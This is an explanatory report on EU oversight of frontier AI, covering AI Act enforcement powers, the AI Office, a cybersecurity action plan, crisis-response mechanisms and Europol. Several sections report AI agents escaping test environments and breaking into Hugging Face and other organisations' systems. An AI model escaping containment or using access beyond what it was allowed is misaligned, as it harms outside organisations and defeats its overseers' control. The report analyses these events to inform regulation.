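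In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the European market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight points to an infringement. Interim measures are the Commission's fastest strong option, but a developer might challenge them in court. Article 93 of the Act does not list them, and the developer could argue that a regulation on procedure cannot add them.

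A recall works only if the developer controls the copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut out European customers within minutes, but it cannot do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but people could still download the weights. CEPS suggests placing legal duties on the platforms that distribute weights, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. That could slow the spread of a dangerous model, although copies would still circulate elsewhere.

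It is also unclear whom the Commission would have to warn. An evaluation might show that a model can exploit a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals use. The Act's confidentiality rules allow for warnings, but they do not clearly oblige the Commission to send one to the hospitals, the software company or ENISA.

### Forty people and a panel

Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, in a reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The counts of 36 and over 40 may differ because they were made at different times or include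 different people.

Either number is small for a unit that has to deal with four kinds of large-scale risk and developers on several continents. In May, five members of Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not seem to match its future tasks. One of them was Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act.

The unit can get help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appoints for two years at a time. Most are academics, and they include specialists in cyberattacks and in testing models. If a simple majority of the panel agrees, it can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and request measures. The Commission can also appoint panel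 members as evaluators without a separate selection procedure.

Even with outside experts, the AI Office needs permanent staff to decide which models to test, notice when a developer's answer is evasive, and defend the findings against the developer's lawyers.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Office also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

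The Commission sent the requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). It did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright.

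His tone sharpened in September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had got into other organisations' systems. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), he said it was high time for the developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

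The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. That day, Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel met again on 23 November.

By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer, restricted a model or opened formal proceedings. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and questionnaires are a normal way to begin. But OpenAI released a new flagship model in September, days after the Commission confirmed its first requests. A year-long investigation could end with findings about a model no longer in use.

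### Testing the powers on the July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Google later reported that their models had also gained access to outside organisations during tests. The OpenAI incident took place shortly before the Commission's powers began, but those powers are well suited to such a case.

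The most useful rule should have been the duty to report serious incidents, which had applied since August 2025. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, yet Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Earlier that year, in May, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the required report on that incident, according to Soares in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

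It is uncertain whether the Commission could now fine OpenAI for that omission. OpenAI could object that the Commission had no power to impose fines in May. The Commission might reply that the failure continued for as long as the report was missing. The Commission has five years from the end of a continuing breach to impose a fine, so the time limit is not the main obstacle.

The power to demand information fits the incident best. The AI Office needs to know what happened, who noticed it and when, and what the company has changed since. Its questions to developers include whether they run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

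An evaluation could establish whether a model can attack a company and whether it tends to do so without instructions. But part of the failure lay in the test environment, and the Commission would learn little about security in the developer's laboratory by running the model on its own computers. It would also have to examine the developer's infrastructure, at least the part that hosts the model.

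If the Commission found a serious risk, it could require better containment. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they could impose, and mentioned cutting a model's internet access until the developer solves the safety problems. Cutting access would address the cause of such incidents more directly than a recall.

A recall would do little, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during the developer's own tests, and withdrawing a model from European customers does not stop its developer from testing it in California. Pandit adds that a developer can say it has shut the model down and is now using a different one. The threat of losing the European market may still persuade a company to accept other measures.

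It is also unclear whether the Act, and therefore any of these powers, applies to a model that is still in testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the exemption for research and testing before release excludes incidents during testing. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is more cautious and told Soares there is no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market.

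The Commission replies that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. The Act gives this view some support, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. Requiring a risk assessment before release would also make little sense if the duties did not cover what happens before release.

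The Commission's view is convincing for a model that its developer sells or is preparing to sell in Europe. According to The Next Web, one of the two models in the July incident was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, it could hardly argue that its duties for Sol did not apply inside the laboratory. The Commission's view is much weaker for a model that the developer never intends to sell, even if that model is more dangerous.

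The research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes by accident fits that definition poorly, even though Hugging Face's systems were real, and a court might not want to stretch the definition.

### What the action plan contains

The European Commission presented its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), COM(2026) 577, on 7 July, two weeks before the incident became public. The plan is a communication, a document in which the Commission announces what it intends to do, and it creates no legal duties for developers or member states. Its nine key actions do not include the working group on defence in the last row of the table.

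| Measure | Who is responsible | Deadline | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU capacity to evaluate AI models | Commission, through a call for applicants | 2027 | No new duties for developers |
| Blueprint for structured access, including contingency measures | Commission, with ENISA | End of 2026 | No, guidance only |
| Secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 | No, participation is voluntary |
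| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI for defence | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 | No |
| Better handling of software flaws | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 | Not by itself, but existing laws such as NIS2 do |
| Pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | ENISA | End of 2026 | No, sponsors volunteer |
| Competition for AI tools that help repair flaws | Commission, with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre | End of 2026 | No |
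| Computing power for testing and running defensive AI | Commission and member states | None | No, the Commission "will aim" to provide it |
| Training for cybersecurity staff | Commission, member states and industry | End of 2026 | No |
| Working group on frontier AI in defence and dual-use systems | Commission, with ENISA, the European Defence Agency and member states | None | No |

The plan's most important measure for assessing models is a European evaluator, which the Commission wants to fund. Most organisations that test frontier models before release are outside the EU, so developers have few European evaluators to choose from. The new body would cover cybersecurity and possibly other fields, such as biology. It would test models, examine developers' safeguards and send early warnings of risks it found. The plan does not specify how the body would share this work with national institutes.

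The new body is supposed to help developers comply with the Act and also support the AI Office that supervises them, and these roles could conflict. When the Commission appoints an independent expert, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that tested a model for OpenAI in spring might not be independent enough to test it for the Commission in autumn. The Commission could avoid this by paying for the tests itself or by giving the two kinds of work to different organisations.

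The access blueprint deals with the problem that ENISA had with Mythos. It is separate from the Cyber Blueprint, the EU's 2025 recommendation on managing cyber crises. The new guidance would set out which authorities, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers should receive a restricted model, based on set criteria, and how they must protect it. A hospital, for example, could then at least see what it needed to do to qualify. Developers would also be able to tell European organisations early about planned access programmes.

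But the plan states that the blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers", so a developer can read the criteria and still refuse. The Commission's power to demand access does not help the hospital either, because it is for evaluating models, not for providing them to network defenders.

The blueprint should also include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government cuts off access, as the US government did in June with its export order. The plan does not specify these measures, which could include keeping a second model ready or agreeing in advance which organisations would get the remaining access first. The Commission also wants to explore buying access jointly with member states. A joint contract might secure better terms from a developer, but it would not protect the buyers from a US government order.

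ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are to run the testing platform. A power company, for example, could test in a simulated copy of its network whether a model repairs flaws reliably or breaks something else. The platform is meant for testing defensive uses, not for checking whether a model complies with the AI Act. Participants have to arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs. The platform will therefore not provide frontier models to companies that cannot get them elsewhere, although those companies may benefit from the results ENISA collects.

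The working group on defence comes closest to the area that the AI Act excludes. It would bring member states together with ENISA and the European Defence Agency, which helps governments develop military equipment jointly, to discuss the risks of using frontier models in defence and in critical dual-use systems. Armies will probably use some of the same models as banks, so it makes sense for their experts to share what they learn. But the group cannot make rules for military use, and governments will decide how much they tell it.

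### The end-of-year deadlines and the Dublin summit

The European Commission's web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November, still described the access blueprint and the testing platform as future work. Both are due by the end of December. The guidance is further along, since ENISA published its paper on frontier AI on the same day as the plan.

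The heads of state or government discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) describes a debate about strengthening Europe's AI industry while dealing with the risks. The European Commission had already connected industry and security in its action plan. It wanted future gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for AI, to become part of a European infrastructure for both AI and cybersecurity.

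Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had said in September that she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. A spokesperson said the same month that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Together, the statements suggest that the Commission was not planning new legislation in response to the incidents.

### Does the plan leave Europe dependent?

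Virkkunen defended the plan by saying that the EU already had strong foundations and now had to focus its existing capabilities, networks and laws. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*, she said speed mattered because criminals may pay more than €1 million for a major software flaw on the grey market, while an AI model can produce a working attack in minutes or hours for a fraction of what human experts cost. New legislation would take years, whereas ENISA can publish advice within weeks.

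This is a good argument for beginning with guidance, but a weaker one for making the access blueprint voluntary. The Commission could have published guidance now and proposed binding rules for later. It may have feared that such rules would lead developers to delay or withhold their most capable models in Europe. The Commission does not discuss this choice in the plan.

Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) criticised the plan for offering mostly recommendations and relying on negotiated access to American models. Three weeks before the plan appeared, CEPS had similarly argued that an EU that has to ask a private company for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure is merely "queuing" for access. CEPS thought the AI Act already covered most of the problem, so it did not call for a new law. It wanted the AI Office to be able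 to test offensive cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on what developers report.

The Commission has since gained the power to demand access for such tests, and the evaluation capacity could provide some of the missing expertise from 2027. The criticism about dependence is harder to answer. The plan warns that Europe could remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others can suddenly switch off. It estimates that developing Europe's own frontier models would require hundreds of billions of euros, much of it from private investors.

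The EU is already funding alternatives. The Commission has awarded computing time to a consortium developing an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, and it is working with France and Germany on a joint research effort. The current EU budget provides about €200 million for AI for cybersecurity. These projects may produce useful defensive tools, but the sums are far below the plan's estimate. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament who follows the Act's implementation, told The Next Web that Europe still lacked "the capital to finance our own alternatives".

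An analysis on the website of the German Marshall Fund, which takes no position of its own, describes full technological sovereignty (complete reliance on European technology) as neither achievable nor a practical goal. The analysis presents the plan, together with American efforts to make frontier models more secure, as a basis for transatlantic talks. It predicts that Europe will gradually move its national security data to European systems, while businesses continue to use American technology. Intelligence services would then be less exposed to another American export order, but power companies and private hospitals would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

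## A cross-border cyber crisis: the EU's response mechanisms step by step

The Commission can use its powers over frontier models only against the companies that develop them. If criminals or a foreign state use a model to attack hospitals in several countries at once, containing the attack falls mostly to national authorities. The EU connects these authorities through networks and procedures designed for all kinds of cyberattacks.

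### From incident to crisis

The *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management*, known as the Cyber Blueprint, sets out who should do what in a cyber crisis. EU ministers approved it on 6 June 2025 to replace a 2017 Commission recommendation.

The Blueprint defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that causes more disruption than a member state can handle or has a significant impact on at least two member states. Such an incident becomes a cyber crisis if it stops the internal market from working properly or poses serious public security and safety risks in several member states or the whole EU. Most incidents stay far below these thresholds. But a ransomware attack that closes a hospital in Aachen and another in Maastricht might count as large-scale, even if Germany and the Netherlands could each cope alone.

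The Blueprint gives no single body the job of formally declaring a large-scale incident. National technicians advise the crisis authorities on whether one may be under way, and each network decides for itself whether to activate its procedures. The ministers gave the crisis authorities until June 2027 to agree on a common scale of severity. Until they do, governments may rate the same attack differently.

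Member states have the "primary responsibility" for responding to an attack that affects them. For example, a hospital's managers and the national authorities decide whether to disconnect its network, and no EU body can overrule them. The Blueprint is not binding either. The European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint* (2025) that a recommendation would signal the governments' commitment and complement the binding laws, above all NIS2. A government that keeps quiet about an attack may therefore be in breach of NIS2, though not of the Blueprint.

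### Technicians, crisis managers and ministers

At the technical level, the national incident response teams (CSIRTs) examine the malicious code and share their findings through their network. CERT-EU takes part on behalf of the EU's own institutions, and ENISA helps combine the national reports into one overview.

EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, handles the operational level. Its members are the national authorities for managing cyber crises, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. If 200 hospitals cannot open their patient records, the CSIRTs look for the flaw, while EU-CyCLONe estimates how long the disruption will last, which other services it could affect and what the ministers need to know. The network can propose measures but cannot order anyone to take them. The Commission is normally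 an observer in EU-CyCLONe, but it becomes a member when a large-scale incident is likely to have a significant effect on services that NIS2 covers, such as health and energy.

At the political level, the Council coordinates the response through the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The member state that holds the Council's rotating presidency, Ireland in the second half of 2026, can start by opening a monitoring page on a shared web platform, where governments and EU bodies exchange information about a crisis that may be developing. In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, also write regular situation reports. In full activation mode, the presidency convenes round tables at which governments and EU bodies coordinate their response and identify gaps in it. The Croatian presidency activated this mode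 in March 2020 because of COVID-19.

The presidency decides whether to activate the IPCR after consulting the affected member states, the Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, who heads the EEAS. According to the Commission's proposal, officials of the Council, the Commission and the EEAS can also agree to activate its information-sharing mode, in consultation with the presidency. The IPCR speeds up political agreement but gives the Council no new powers over national police forces, hospitals or power companies.

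The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint* (2025) list the EU bodies involved in a cyber crisis, including ENISA, Europol and a network of military incident teams. The AI Office is not on the list, and the main provisions of the adopted Blueprint do not give it a task either. It can still contribute because it is part of the Commission, but others in the Commission would have to think of involving it.

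### Reserve teams and sanctions

A member state that cannot cope can request help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created by the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025. The reserve consists of private security firms that the EU selected in advance. Under the Blueprint, they should start work within 24 hours of the request. The Commission has overall responsibility for the reserve, and ENISA runs all or part of it.

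The reserve could matter most to small countries, whose incident teams might have to help dozens of hospitals at once. However, belonging to the reserve does not give a security firm access to a restricted model such as Mythos 5. If the attackers have such a model and the reserve team does not, the team may take much longer to find the flaw than the attackers did.

Since 2017, the EU has had a cyber diplomacy toolbox for responding to the attackers themselves. It ranges from joint statements to sanctions such as travel bans and frozen bank accounts. The High Representative proposes measures, and the Council must agree unanimously on sanctions. Each government decides for itself whether to blame a particular state for an attack, so a common response can take months even when the technical evidence is good.

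### The solidarity clause and mutual assistance

Under Article 222 TFEU, the solidarity clause, the EU and its member states must act jointly if a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. The affected government has to ask for help. The EU must then mobilise all the instruments it has, including military resources that member states make available. A cyberattack that left a region without electricity for days could qualify as a man-made disaster, even if the government did not know who was behind it.

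Under the Council's 2014 rules for the solidarity clause, a government should first use existing national and EU mechanisms, and the crisis must clearly overwhelm its capabilities. Once a government invokes the clause, the Council presidency must activate the IPCR. No government invoked the clause during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that governments would probably not do so for a cyberattack unless the damage was extreme.

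Article 42(7) TEU applies to armed aggression against a member state on its territory. The other member states then owe it aid and assistance "by all the means in their power", although the article does not affect the neutrality of countries such as Austria or the NATO commitments of others. The EU institutions do not run this assistance. When France invoked the article in November 2015 after the terrorist attacks in Paris, it agreed on the details with each government separately.

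The treaty does not specify when a cyberattack amounts to armed aggression. Stealing patient records would almost certainly not qualify, but an attack that killed many people by shutting down hospitals and power stations might. The attacked government would have to make that judgement first, and the other member states would then decide what help to give. It would not matter legally whether the attackers had used an AI model.

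### One flaw in three countries

Suppose hospitals and grid operators in Austria, Belgium and Slovenia use the same remote-maintenance program. Attackers use an AI model to find a flaw in it that nobody else knows about. At two o'clock on a Monday morning, they begin locking the hospitals and grid operators out of their systems.

In the first few hours, night staff at an Austrian hospital cannot open patient records, and a Slovenian grid operator loses remote control of several substations. The hospital and the operator each call their national incident response team. The hospital's managers decide whether to send ambulances elsewhere, and the grid operator sends engineers to run the substations by hand. Nobody has connected the two cases yet, so the AI Office does not know about them and cannot help.

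NIS2 gives the affected organisations 24 hours to send an early warning, which must indicate whether they suspect a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. By Monday afternoon the three national teams have compared samples through the CSIRTs network and found that the same program is involved, and they inform ENISA. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires the program's manufacturer to send a warning within 24 hours.

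The authorities now have to decide what to tell the public. If they name the program, other hospitals can switch it off, but other attackers will also know where to look. Public communication during a crisis is a national responsibility, and the governments can only try to coordinate it. If Belgium publishes a warning on Monday evening while Austria wants to wait for a fix, Austria's hospitals will be exposed anyway.

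EU-CyCLONe activates its procedures that night, and the Commission takes part as a member. The AI Office could not expect to hear of the attack through official channels before this point. Because the attackers moved through hundreds of networks within minutes, the technicians may suspect them of using an AI model, but the malicious code may not reveal which one. The best evidence could be in a developer's records of what its customers asked the model to do.

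The AI Office could therefore ask the large developers to search their records and block suspicious accounts. It can demand information formally, but a phone call would be faster, and a developer that wants to stop the misuse would probably cooperate. If the attackers have downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the developer will have no records of their use. The AI Office could still ask its experts what the model can do, which would help the incident teams predict the attackers' next steps.

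On Tuesday Slovenia requests help from the Cybersecurity Reserve, and the first specialists should start work by Wednesday. EU-CyCLONe assesses the damage in all three countries and briefs the Council. The Irish presidency activates the IPCR in information-sharing mode, so ministers in the other member states also receive situation reports. Within 72 hours of discovering the incident, the hospitals and grid operators must send their national authorities a fuller notification with a first assessment of its severity.

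The developer may also have to report to the AI Office. Under the Code of Practice, it has two days to report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with five for a cybersecurity breach. The deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement, not from the attack. A developer that does not examine its records may therefore remain unaware, and the clock does not start, while the incident teams look for information it has.

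By Thursday parts of Belgium have no electricity, and the presidency moves to full activation. The ministers discuss how to share electricity and what to tell the public. The Commission's emergency centre can arrange for other countries to send generators to hospitals, and police forces follow a separate emergency protocol with Europol's support. The Commission could also order the developer to restrict the model if the legal conditions for interim measures are met. This might prevent further attacks from the developer's servers, but it would not restore patient records.

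### When intelligence services and armed forces take over

Intelligence services may become involved long before Thursday. Suppose that on Tuesday a Belgian service recognises one of the attackers' servers from an earlier operation by a foreign state. The Belgian government decides for itself when the case becomes a matter of national security. No EU rule sets that point, and no EU body has to agree to the decision.

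The civilian work continues because the hospitals still need their records, but the Belgian authorities may stop telling EU-CyCLONe how they identify the attackers, since a leak could show the foreign state how to hide. The Belgian intelligence service can warn its Austrian and Slovenian counterparts directly. It can also choose to send an assessment to the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity, through which the High Representative receives intelligence from member states. The technicians in Vienna might therefore know less about the attack than the intelligence service in the same city.

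Belgium would need authority under national and international law for its armed forces to disrupt the attackers' servers, but it would not need permission from EU-CyCLONe. The Council of the European Union has invited, but not required, affected states to tell EU-CyCLONe and the EEAS when they use military capabilities in a cyber crisis, provided that the state and whoever provides the capability agree to share this. This protects secret operations, but it also means that an undisclosed operation could destroy evidence that police in Slovenia need, or shut down a server that an Austrian team is quietly observing.

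The diplomatic response would probably take weeks or months. If the three governments agree that a foreign state was responsible, they can ask for sanctions, and if people have died, one of them might consider invoking Article 42(7). ENISA can later review the incident and recommend improvements.

The AI Office's investigation would also be slow. In the real case of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and three other firms, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December, months after the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. This pace is normal for a regulator that has to prove an infringement, but too slow to help during an attack.

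### If the threat were biological

If somebody used a model to help create a dangerous pathogen, doctors and national health authorities would probably be the first to notice. Under the EU's 2022 regulation on serious cross-border threats to health, those authorities must report such a threat through the Early Warning and Response System, normally within 24 hours. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control assesses the risk, and the Health Security Committee, made up of member states' representatives, coordinates the response. The Commission can recognise a public health emergency at EU level and help buy vaccines and medicines.

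National governments would still decide on measures such as quarantine, and police and intelligence services would look for whoever released the pathogen. The presidency could activate the IPCR, and the AI Office could examine whether the developer had properly tested the model for this danger. EU-CyCLONe would have no role unless the attackers also targeted computer systems.

### What exercises have tested

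Outsiders can't easily tell how these procedures would work under pressure. Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025) analysed the relevant laws and policy documents in *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management in the European Union*. They found that the new laws greatly increase incident reporting, but that how crisis management actually works remains unclear, especially at EU level.

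The Blueprint partly addresses this criticism by describing which body informs which. It does not specify who has the final say if the CSIRTs want to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready and ministers want to warn the public immediately. The criticism is also based on documents, so it cannot show how well officials who know each other would improvise.

Exercises could provide better evidence. ANSSI ran a cyber crisis exercise with an AI scenario during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but this was four months before ministers adopted the Blueprint, so the exercise could not have tested the new arrangements. The Blueprint invites ENISA to test them, with the political level taking part, in the next Cyber Europe, the agency's regular large-scale exercise. It also recommends exercises with NATO and with military cyber units, but does not require any of these exercises to include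 an AI model.

An AI scenario would be worth adding because it would test contacts that an ordinary exercise may leave out. Participants would have to find out whether EU-CyCLONe knows whom to call at the AI Office, whether the AI Office can reach a developer in California at night, and what happens if the developer's lawyers refuse to hand over customer records.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

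A real warning tested a different part of the system on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate acceleration of the switch to post-quantum cryptography. This is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA protects the US government's most sensitive networks and intercepts foreign communications. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto* that the agency was addressing the operators and manufacturers of US national security systems. Its new reason for urgency was that AI companies had reported discoveries to the US government that affected the security of some encryption already in use.

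Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms and will not publish their methods, but they plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

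The US government had known for some time. Lausson (2026), in *Les progrès IA sur la cryptographie sont graves*, cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies in the preceding weeks to suspend their cryptography research and leave it to the agency. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) adds that the companies continued testing despite an earlier request to stop expanding this research. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses quickly and discussed with US officials what to make public.

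Britain also received information that the public did not have. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, that it was valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which has no EU members. That may explain the briefing, but neither government has said so.

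### What European authorities said, and when

On 3 December, the day after the NSA's warning, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission shared the NSA's concerns and wanted the Quantum Act adopted quickly, according to *Κομισιόν* (Gaveas, 2026). The target date for protecting critical infrastructure remained 2030, and it was unclear whether the Commission had begun to upgrade its own encryption. Regnier also denied that a cyberattack had caused problems in the Commission's computer systems that morning, attributing them to network maintenance.

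The Commission had proposed the Quantum Act nine days earlier. The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026) describes it mainly as a law to support quantum research and industry, with measures to prepare digital systems for post-quantum cryptography. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it cannot serve as an emergency response. A hospital can replace its encryption without waiting for the law, but it needs suppliers that offer suitable products.

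In Germany, the BSI's public position changed within weeks. In *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), a part of its annual report last updated on 16 November, the BSI named quantum computers as the threat and described a transition lasting until 2035. On 3 December, it recommended a quick and consistent switch to quantum-safe cryptography (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). A day later, Claessens (2026) reported in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines. In mid-November, the BSI may not have known about the discoveries, or it may have had to keep them confidential.

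France's agency, ANSSI, published a notice on 4 December, one day before the companies' joint statement. It wrote that, as far as it knew, the recent results had no immediate practical consequences. But its technical analysis concerned a different discovery, in four papers that Anthropic had published on 1 December. The papers dealt with lattices, the mathematical structures that several of the new post-quantum standards rely on. The attack they described would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it useless in practice. ANSSI repeated its advice to move all sensitive systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and to combine old and new methods in case one fails.

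Anthropic gave the lattice papers to a group of cryptographers about two weeks before publication, which allowed them to publish an assessment and recommendations. An attack on encryption that banks and hospitals still use would be harder to share, but the example shows that a developer does not have to choose between telling one government and telling everyone.

The public record does not show when any EU authority learned of the weaknesses that the US government was keeping secret. All known reactions came after the NSA's warning. ENISA is not known to have commented on the weaknesses, though it may have informed national teams privately. No authority in the EU is known to have confirmed the discovery, as the British agency did. Some governments may still have received a confidential briefing, since intelligence services do not normally announce what their allies tell them.

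### Why nobody had to tell the EU

The two companies probably had no duty under EU law to warn a European authority. The Blueprint defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, so a weakness that nobody has exploited does not qualify. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour rule does not cover such weaknesses either. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but finding a mathematical weakness during a test does not count as one. Since the models were unreleased, the companies could also argue that the AI Act did not yet apply to them.

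European authorities could have acted on the NSA's warning even without the technical details. The Irish presidency could have opened an IPCR monitoring page, because such a page is meant for crises that may be developing. EU-CyCLONe could have compared the member states' plans for replacing vulnerable encryption. The Commission could have asked Anthropic and OpenAI for a confidential briefing. Some of this may have happened without any public announcement.

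A late warning can do harm even if nobody can break the encryption today. Attackers already collect encrypted data to read later, as the NSA pointed out. If a foreign intelligence service copies a hospital's encrypted patient records before the hospital changes its encryption, the change will not protect those copies.

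## Europol: AI-enabled crime and terrorism between police and intelligence services

Criminals who use AI often have victims and accomplices in several countries, but the police who pursue them have powers only in their own country. Europol, the EU's police agency in The Hague, connects these police forces. Because its mandate includes terrorism, some of its cases also concern the intelligence services.

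### A police agency that cannot arrest anyone

Under Article 88 TFEU, Europol supports national police forces against terrorism and serious cross-border crime. It may collect, analyse and exchange information, and organise investigations jointly with national authorities. It needs a country's agreement for any operation there, and coercive measures such as searches and arrests are the "exclusive responsibility" of the national authorities.

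Under the Europol Regulation of 2016, which the EU amended in 2022, Europol can ask a member state to open an investigation, and the state can refuse. Member states must send Europol the information it needs for its work, unless this would harm their essential security interests, endanger an investigation or a person, or reveal intelligence activities in the field of national security.

### The cybercrime centre, the lab and the emergency protocol

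Europol opened its European Cybercrime Centre in 2013. Its analysts compare malicious code, payment records and other data from national investigations, and may notice that police in two countries are looking for the same person. The centre also hosts the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, in which officers from EU and non-EU countries work on cases together.

The Innovation Lab, set up in 2019, develops tools for the police and studies how criminals might use new technology. In 2023, for example, it examined how ChatGPT could be misused. It also works with the European Clearing Board, the police group that Statewatch found had influenced the AI Act. The lab has no legal right to test a restricted model so, like ENISA, it depends on developers for access.

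The EU Law Enforcement Emergency Response Protocol covers major cyberattacks, such as one that locks hospitals in several countries out of their systems. The Council adopted it in 2018, a year after the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world within hours. The protocol has seven steps. The cybercrime centre and its partners identify the attack, classify the threat, set up a coordination centre, warn other police forces and agree on an operational plan. After the investigation, they formally close the emergency response. The protocol applies only if they suspect a crime, so a failed software update would not trigger it.

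Police and technicians may want different things in such a crisis. A hospital that wipes an infected server can treat patients again sooner, but may destroy the only trace of the attackers. The protocol therefore stresses preserving evidence, although Europol cannot order the hospital not to wipe the server.

Europol cannot compel the developer of a commercial AI model to hand over records of what attackers asked the model to do. Since August 2026, however, the EU's e-evidence rules have allowed judicial authorities in one member state to order a service provider represented in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover services that store data for their users, which probably includes many chatbots.

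### Operation Cumberland

Danish police opened one of the first large investigations into child sexual abuse images made with AI. In November 2024 they arrested a Danish man who ran an online platform where users paid for such images, as Janofsky reports in *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests*. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the suspect also produced images. About 1,500 people belonged to the platform's inner community, where they exchanged advice on using the technology and avoiding detection.

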